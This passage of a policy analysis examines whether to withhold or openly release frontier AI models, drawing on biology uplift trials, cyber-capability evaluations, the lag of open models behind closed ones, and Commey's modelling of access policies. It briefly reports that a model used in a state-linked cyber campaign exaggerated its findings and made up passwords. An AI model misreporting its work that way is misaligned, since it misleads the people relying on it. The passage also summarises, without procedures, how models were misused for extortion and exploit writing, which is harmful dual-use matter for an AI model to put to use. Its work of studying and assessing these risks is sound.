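The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* reported in June that researchers lacked the access to verify the company's claims. It cited Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, who had told Bloomberg that the claims were hard to assess.

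The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, and the security company XBOW judged it significantly better than all existing models at exploiting websites. These outside tests are fairly good evidence against Schneier's claim about the model's abilities, though being better at attacks doesn't prove that it finds more flaws.

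He has a stronger case about the missing details. Anthropic can't safely describe a flaw that nobody has repaired, so in April it published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and in practice nobody can work backwards from it to the contents. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding in April, but not that the flaw was serious or that a cheaper model would have missed it.

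Only people with access to the model can settle those questions. Giving more academics vetted access and letting them publish their findings would answer much of the criticism at little extra risk. Anthropic did promise in June to give priority to safety testers, among others.

### Impostors and insiders

An identity check can establish who applicants are, but not what they intend. A front company run by an intelligence service could have genuine registration papers and qualified staff, and an honest company could employ someone willing to sell exploits. The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and told them to apply again.

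The case for vetted access doesn't depend on perfect vetting, because the provider can keep monitoring users after admitting them. An impostor who misuses the model leaves evidence and may lose access before doing much harm.

But the provider has to notice misuse. Careful attackers could spread their work across several accounts or disguise it as ordinary testing, which is easy because real testers write exploits too. Many of the security rules also rely on organisations to report honestly on themselves. Vetting should work well against casual criminals, who won't want to identify themselves, but much less well against a patient government.

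### Commercial interest

Selective access gives Anthropic and OpenAI "the best of both worlds", in the words of Axios, because they can keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and still charge for them as they consider selling shares to the public. After using up their free credits, Glasswing members were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and got the model before most of their competitors.

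A company interested only in revenue would probably have sold Mythos Preview to everyone, so the restriction lost Anthropic some revenue. Still, a restriction that at first serves both safety and profit can later serve mainly profit. Once a comparable model is free to download, a developer might keep tight restrictions mainly because customers pay extra for verified access. Developers could reduce suspicion of this motive by announcing in advance what would make them lift a restriction, such as the release of open weights that match the model in independent tests.

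## How much a widely available model adds to what attackers can already do

Supporters of open release tend to think that a published model adds little to what attackers already have. Supporters of legal limits think it could add a great deal, at least in biology. Supporters of staged access think the amount it adds changes as equivalents appear. To test these claims, researchers have to compare an attacker who has the model with the same attacker using only search engines, textbooks, older models and ordinary tools.

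Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this comparison into a procedure. It has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists roughly as follows:

1. Specify who might attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what publishing the weights would add.
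5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to earlier work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to say how large the marginal risk was. They also found that people who seemed to disagree had often studied different steps of the procedure. For example, showing that a model gives accurate advice about viruses doesn't establish whether people could already find that advice in a library. Since then, researchers have run several trials in biology that make this comparison directly, but the evidence on cyberattacks is still mostly indirect.

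### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn that knowledge into working experiments.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped BSL-2 laboratory. They received goals instead of instructions and had to work out which materials to request. Three of their tasks made up the core of the procedure for producing a virus from its genetic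 sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and making virus particles. The virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells, not a dangerous pathogen.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks. Because so few succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

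The AI group did better on smaller measures. About 69 percent completed the cell culture, against 55 percent of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concludes that there is "some confidence there was not a large effect". Because the range extends to a 2.6-fold increase, that conclusion is fair for novices using mid-2025 models only if an increase of that size doesn't count as large.

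Both groups succeeded less often than forecasters and experts had expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The respondents predicted that 12 percent would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to modify bacteria to produce a small protein fragment. The pilot had only ten participants, too few to tell a real effect from chance.

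### Why test scores and laboratory results disagree

AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34 percent of the AI group had.

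In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on difficult biology problems. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between having AI and not having it, while 47 with science and programming backgrounds worked either with AI or without it throughout. AI made the novices 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and on three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, puts accuracy at about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. Those figures give a smaller ratio than 4.16 and mean that novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

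Results from tests and laboratories differ partly because experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which details matter, or notice when the model's answer is wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

Laboratory work also involves skills that are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A long procedure fails if any step fails. If each of ten steps had an 80 percent chance of success, about 11 percent of attempts would succeed, and a model that made one step certain would raise this to only about 13 percent.

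In the trial, the researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But participants had only 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study at home, whereas a determined attacker could take years.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience for protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial partly supports them. Researchers had expected people to need hands-on teaching to learn cell culture, yet more than half of the internet group learned it without any. Combining several such skills was evidently much harder.

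### Results from older models

The laboratory trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and the models' mistakes affected its result. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Only 12 of the 77 participants with AI had completed the DNA assembly task. The original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right materials, so most of those 56 appeared to have failed at the bench.

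But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41 percent, compared with 21 percent when all 56 are counted. The rest had already gone wrong on a problem they could have solved on a computer, often after bad advice from a model.

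Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit, or it might find that participants with better advice just fail at the next difficult step. The 2025 result is a poor basis for deciding whether to publish a model in 2027, although it is good evidence about the models tested.

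### Large effects for a few people

A model can greatly increase the expected number of successful attacks by helping a few people, even if its average effect is small. Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out an attack. A model doesn't help 990 of them, who have no chance of success either way, but it raises the chance for each of the other ten from 1 percent to 30 percent. The average chance across all 1,000 rises by only 0.29 percentage points, but the expected number of successful attacks rises thirtyfold, from 0.1 to 3. A trial that gave the model to 77 people drawn at random from such a population would have a 46 percent chance of including nobody the model helps.

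Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which one person's score greatly raised a group's average. Before publishing the weights of its model Beam, the company asked 20 people without scientific training to spend five hours planning the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese open model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have fallen from 6.6 to about 1.1.

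Reflection AI treats the participant who scored 56 as an outlier and concludes that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material help. The study can't support that conclusion, because it had no group working without AI. It does provide weak evidence that Beam helps novices no more than Kimi K3. The high scorer matters most to anyone worried about rare, capable attackers, but the study can't show whether that person would have done as well with a search engine.

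Trials with trained biologists suggest that AI may help people more if they are already skilled. In a 2024 OpenAI study, AI raised the accuracy of biology PhDs' answers about creating a biological threat by 0.88 points out of ten and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In a later trial with 33 participants, which Anthropic reported alongside Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it when planning for a catastrophic scenario. Even their best plans were not fully workable. In legitimate research, OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made one DNA-cloning protocol 79 times as efficient.

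Someone who already knows how to make a weapon, however, doesn't need a model and may only save time by using one. The largest change may be for people between novices and these specialists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting. The published laboratory trials have concentrated on novices, so they leave out both groups. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

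### Documented use in cyberattacks

Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence of this in 2025, mainly from AI companies' own investigations. That August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November, it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in that campaign, which succeeded in a few cases. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up passwords.

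These cases don't show what the attackers would have done without AI. A state could have assigned more people to the November campaign, so AI may mainly have saved it labour. A lone criminal, however, would probably have found it much harder to extort 17 organisations by hand.

Both cases also involved a hosted model, which Anthropic could monitor. Developers cannot monitor downloaded models in this way, so the small number of documented attacks using open-weight models is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

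AI models have improved rapidly in tests of cyber skills. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 percent of the tasks that AISI rated as apprentice level. Two years later they completed about half, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model to finish any task that would normally require more than ten years' experience. These results make a large marginal risk more plausible, but they don't measure it, because they don't show how well an attacker would do with a substitute for the model.

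Anthropic's tests of weaker models after the Fable 5 jailbreak came closer to the right comparison, but they didn't cover harder attacks that only the strongest models can carry out.

### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

Some of the most reassuring data on cyberattacks show that the share of software flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, even as more flaws are recorded. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the number recorded that year had already passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

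This does show that finding a flaw is different from attacking someone with it. Attackers need a flaw in software that their targets use, a reliable exploit and some way to profit. If attackers had used every flaw that AI found, the share would have risen sharply.

But if the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stays the same while the total grows, the number they exploit grows too. At 1.4 percent, attackers would exploit 700 of 50,000 recorded flaws and 1,400 of 100,000.

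The figure also leaves out most of what determines the harm:

- Some exploitation goes unnoticed, and attackers may not use a newly recorded flaw until later.
- One exploited flaw might affect a single company or thousands of hospitals.
- AI may help attackers exploit the same flaws sooner, before people install the fixes.
- AI may help with fraud or stolen passwords, which need no software flaw at all.

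The total includes flaws that defenders found with AI and fixed before anyone attacked. Many of these may be too minor to interest attackers, which would hold the percentage down even if AI were making criminals much more effective. Better security monitoring could also push the percentage up by revealing attacks that previously went unseen. The 1.4 percent figure is evidence that attacks have not suddenly surged in proportion to the new discoveries, but it doesn't measure how much any particular model added.

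### When each release raises the baseline

A developer that compares its model with what attackers already have must decide which existing technology to count. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use.

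The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on biological risk "Limited", meaning that it did not materially increase the threat relative to comparable open models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61 percent, the highest of 13 open models. But GLM-5.2 scored 60.7 percent, so Beam added almost nothing by that measure. All 13 beat the test's 31 percent reference score for human experts, so even the weakest made expert-level answers more widely available than they would be without AI.

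Critics object that this lets the total risk climb without any developer being held responsible. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of small increases can be accepted one at a time, as Bengio and colleagues' example of fifteen releases illustrates. Small increases are also hard to detect. The Active Site trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial of that size would almost certainly miss an increase of 10 percent, so a developer could honestly report after each release that it had found no added risk.

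Competition can speed up the erosion of safety standards. When OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in 2025, it concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this standard of comparison a "moving target", and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks without comparable evaluations. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that safety standards could erode gradually, or collapse suddenly if one company's decision leads many others to relax their precautions.

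A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, makes a moral objection. It argues by analogy that a laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic isn't acceptable just because another laboratory is equally careless.

The analogy is persuasive about laboratories because each one adds to the total risk, but an attacker who already has one model may gain nothing from a second that is equally capable. Withholding Beam would not remove Kimi K3 from anyone's computer, but it would deprive legitimate users of whatever Beam does better. The rise in the baseline may be dangerous, but one developer can't reverse it by ignoring other people's models. A shared limit on what anyone may publish would address the rise directly.

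The argument that a new model adds little because attackers already have similar ones holds only to the extent that the models are substitutes. A new model may be cheaper to run, easier to use or better at the one step where an attacker is stuck. GovAI adds that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users even if the models are equally capable. The argument fails for an open model that is more capable than all other open models, because attackers have no equivalent to download. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which favours openness, accepts that the risks of a model at the frontier may be novel and unfamiliar.

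Developers could report how a new model compares with both existing AI models and a fixed pre-AI baseline. The first comparison shows a company what its own release would change, and the second shows governments how much all the releases together have changed the risk. To make both comparisons, a trial like Reflection AI's would need a third group of ten people with a search engine and no AI.

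## How long withholding a model delays misuse, and whom it delays

Withholding a model's weights prevents misuse only until attackers get an adequate substitute. For many attackers, that will be the next open model that is good enough, so researchers usually estimate the delay by measuring how far open models trail closed ones. In a study published in July 2026, AISI estimated that gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

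### The lag on cyber tasks

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. The easiest require only a technical background, and the hardest eight usually require someone with at least ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

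Open models did worse when they had to carry out a long attack on their own. AISI tests this on simulated company networks, including "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for cyberattacks even when new. The range of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model at the time, and DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was longer.

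AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It ran those tests internally and hasn't published results for each model, so outsiders can't check how much the gap has narrowed.

Open models were also much cheaper to use than their closed equivalents. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 45 times for the cost of running Opus 4.5 once. AISI took the prices from the developers' services but ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs may differ.

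AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because there were only a few, and they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The study covers only cyber skills, so its figures shouldn't be applied to biology. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were older than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. The July study therefore couldn't show how soon an open model would repeat those jumps.

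*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government testers at CAISI, also put the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber skills. The model's overall abilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had rated the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on its own software test, whose answers had not leaked into training data. A lag estimated only from developers' own scores would probably be too short.

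### Kimi K3 and later models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before its weights came out. It fell far behind the strongest closed models on the hardest work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The best result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The strongest closed models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

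Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall on the test, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2 and 76 percent for the leading American models. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, against step 28.5 for the best closed models, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the average understates the risk from Kimi K3. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so members of the public would have got less help from those models.

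Two later measurements suggest that the cyber lag has stayed roughly the same. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from several cyber benchmarks. In October, the best open model on that index, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the top closed models had six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

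This gives a rough measure of how long Project Glasswing's head start lasted. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. If so, an open model with similar skill at attacking networks arrived about seven months after Glasswing began in April. Anthropic predicted in June that many companies would have such models in 6 to 12 months, and Moonshot had one after about five. Results on the new networks don't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can also write the browser exploits that Kimi K3 failed to write.

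Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the release of each open model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on a general index. The gap depends heavily on when it is measured. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because no open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at four months in the first part of 2026. A model can evidently be two months behind in general ability and five months behind at attacking networks, so general rankings are a poor guide to when a particular dangerous capability will become available.

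### What a lag in months leaves out

When models improve faster, the same lag means a larger difference in ability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If an open model is L months behind the best closed model and task length doubles every D months, the closed model can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. With a 5.5-month lag, that is 1.6 times as long at the older doubling time and 2.25 times at the newer one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends.

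A five-month head start may give defenders a larger advantage than it would have in 2025, because the capability gap between the closed model and the open one is wider. Defenders also face a bigger jump in attackers' abilities when the head start ends.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models are currently about 4.4 months behind, and would catch up if both trends continued. But Mozilla favours open models, and a trend fitted to a few releases can change with the next one. AISI's December result on cyber skills suggests that the lag is steady.

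### Distillation

Developers with weaker models can catch up by distillation. They send a stronger model many questions and tasks, record its answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. They don't need the stronger model's weights, so offering a model only as a hosted service doesn't prevent distillation.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that this practice, known as distillation, could also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so training examples collected from Fable would contain few good exploits. A model trained on them could learn Fable's general skills but not the dangerous ones.

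This explanation is possible, but the same facts have a simpler one. A model a few months behind the frontier would probably fail at the hardest exploits however its developer trained it. Claude Opus 4.6 also fell far short of Mythos Preview when Anthropic tested how well each could take over software, and Anthropic's filters can't explain that. There was also little time, because the export order in June meant that Fable 5 was available to the public for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out.

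If The Decoder is right, though, safeguards that stop a hosted model's users from misusing it also keep dangerous skills out of the models that competitors train on its answers. Restricting who can use a model should have a similar effect, since competitors without access can't collect its answers to train on.

### Theft, independent development and compute

Stealing a model's weights would cut the delay to almost nothing for the thief. Everyone else would still have to wait, unless the thief leaked the weights. Studies of open models couldn't detect such a theft if a government kept it secret, as it would have good reason to do.

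Other developers may also reach the same capability independently. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and, according to sceptics cited by Epoch AI, matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 solved more hacking puzzles than Mythos Preview (70.5 percent against 65.6) but scored lower on browser exploits (40.7 percent against 57.2). Withholding Mythos Preview therefore gave Anthropic sole control of only some of these abilities. OpenAI still had safeguards on GPT-5.5, so attackers who used it faced obstacles that an open model wouldn't present.

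A weaker model with better tools is sometimes enough for an attacker. Aspen Digital cites work by Niels Provos suggesting that a good harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and runs its code, can give weaker models abilities like those of frontier models. Lag studies that test every model with a standard harness could miss this effect.

A shortage of chips in China probably lengthens the lag, because Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models, which can substitute for withheld ones. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls. If so, the controls are delaying Moonshot less than intended.

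Developers can also choose to lengthen the lag. Before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's test networks. Either the reduction was small, or it mainly affected skills that those tests don't measure.

### Who has to wait

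A single estimate of how long withholding a model delays access can't show whether it delays the right people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats withholding as a race between adversaries and defenders to find substitutes. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains software has fewer options. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model mostly delays the defenders.

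Commey gives each group a constant rate of finding a substitute, λS for sophisticated adversaries and λD for defenders. At a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still waiting after t years is exp(−λt). The rates for separate routes add together. Suppose an adversary would need an average of ten years to steal a model, two years to distil it, or one year to get a foreign equivalent. The combined rate is 0.1 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.6 per year, so the average wait is seven and a half months.

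Publishing the weights gives everyone the model immediately. It adds nothing for people who would have found a substitute by time t anyway, so the expected gain for a group is:

added capability at time t = q × exp(−λt)

Here q is how much the model helps someone in that group. In one of Commey's examples, t is one year and q is 1 for both groups. λS is 0.2, so adversaries would wait five years on average, and λD is 1.5, so defenders would wait only eight months. Release adds exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 to the adversaries and exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 to the defenders, so adversaries gain 3.7 times as much as defenders.

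If the rates are swapped, so that λS is 1.5 and λD is 0.2, defenders gain 0.82 and adversaries gain 0.22. The model and its dangers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the groups' other options.

An adversary who substitutes faster than a defender can still gain more from release if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. With λS = 2 and λD = 0.5, adversaries substitute four times as fast as defenders. If the model is worth 5 to an adversary and 1 to a defender, the adversary gains 5 × exp(−2) ≈ 0.68 from release and the defender gains exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

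Commey puts casual attackers in a separate group because they have few ways to get a substitute. If the rate at which they find one is close to zero, release gives them nearly the full value of the model, however long the wait. This is the best argument for withholding, but it assumes that no other developer is about to release a similar model. In practice, casual attackers can use the next open model too. The measured lag probably fits them better than anyone else, since open models are their main route. Withholding a model might then delay them by about half a year, or somewhat longer if they struggle to set up the substitute, while states may be delayed much less.

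Some defenders wait longer than attackers because they follow rules that attackers ignore. A bank or government agency may refuse to run Chinese models. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind. An attacker can download Kimi. The bank can buy hosted access to a better American model at once, but that model's safeguards may block the bank's security work, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its own breach. Vetted access is meant to solve this problem, and it raises λD without raising λS for anyone who can't pass the checks.

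Commey also finds a break-even point between controlled access and open release in a simple version of the analysis, where harm grows in proportion to capability. Suppose that, if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute for the model, release would be worse than control by 60 percent of the harm they would do by having the model from the start. Release becomes the better choice once they would have a substitute for 60 percent of the future anyway, with later years counting for less. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, this happens when their average wait for a substitute is shorter than about 23 months. If casual misuse is severe enough, there is no break-even point, and control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

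### Whether defenders can use the time

A defender-first window helps only if defenders deploy protection before adversaries get a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance of this as:

chance of deploying in time = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders beat adversaries in a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that one of them finishes before the window closes.

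For cyber defence, Commey assumes that defenders deploy at a rate of 2.5 per year, which means they take almost five months on average. If the window lasts half a year and we assume, for illustration, that adversaries wait 5.5 months on average (the middle of AISI's range), then λS is 12/5.5 ≈ 2.18, and the chance that defenders deploy in time is 2.5/4.68 × (1 − exp(−2.34)) ≈ 0.48.

Faster deployment improves defenders' chance of installing fixes in time much more than extending the window does. Even if the window never closed, that chance would rise only to 53 percent, because adversaries would often find a substitute first. If defenders took about five weeks on average to deploy fixes, the chance with a half-year window would be 82 percent. Developers who want to lengthen a head start would do better to pay for people who can check and install fixes.

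The 48 percent figure is an illustration, not an estimate, mainly because AISI measured the time between the releases of two models with similar scores rather than how long a particular attacker would wait. One attacker might steal the model in a week, while another might download an open one but lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, although customers can also pay someone else to host it.

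The result also depends on the assumption of a constant rate. Under that assumption, an adversary with an average wait of 5.5 months has a 42 percent chance of getting a substitute within three months, but AISI measured no lag that short. If the substitute instead arrived after exactly 5.5 months, defenders would have a 68 percent chance of deploying in time. That is 20 percentage points higher than under a constant rate with the same average wait.

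Commey's deployment rate is also an assumption, and early results from Project Glasswing suggest it could be optimistic for open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent, according to Aspen Digital. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down. At a rate of 2.5, about 27 percent of deployments should finish in the 45 days between Glasswing's launch and that date. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the reports were less than 45 days old, but the 14 percent also includes patches that users may not have installed yet.

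Defenders' fixes can also help attackers. The formula leaves this out because it treats the two sides as independent. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would only have had to click once.

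The odds of deploying a defence in time are much worse for biology. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the lag for biological skills, but if it were also 5.5 months and a vaccine or other defence took three years on average, the chance of deploying the defence within a half-year window would be about 9 percent.

### Comparing four policies

Commey then adds the other costs and benefits and compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer hosts the model for approved users indefinitely. Under a defender-first window, the developer gives selected defenders the model before publishing its weights with safeguards. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions.

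The comparison has 13 inputs, including how quickly each group finds substitutes, the harm from casual misuse, the value of broad access, and the loss from being unable to recall the weights. Commey chose a range for each input, spread 2,048 combinations across those ranges, and worked out which policy did best for each combination. The table also shows the results for wider ranges.

| Policy | Best at this share of points, main ranges | Best at this share of points, wider ranges |
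|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares, such as the 43.6 percent for safeguarded open weights, are not the probabilities that each policy is best for a real model, because nobody knows whether real models are spread evenly across Commey's ranges. Controlled access nearly ties for first place with wider ranges but is best at only 7.7 percent of points with narrower ones.

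The harm from casual misuse affects the result more than the speed of adversaries does. Controlled access is best at 2.5 percent of points in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2 percent in the highest. Its share falls only from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter for adversaries to 12.9 percent in the fastest. The assumed benefits of openness also matter a great deal, and as they grow, the share for controlled access drops from 31.5 to 6.5 percent. Two people who agree on how long a model can be withheld may therefore still disagree about whether to publish it.

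In Commey's single baseline case, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. That length is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so it isn't a recommendation. The window beat the next policy by less than 0.01 units of welfare in 118 of 642 cases, compared with a typical margin of 0.227.

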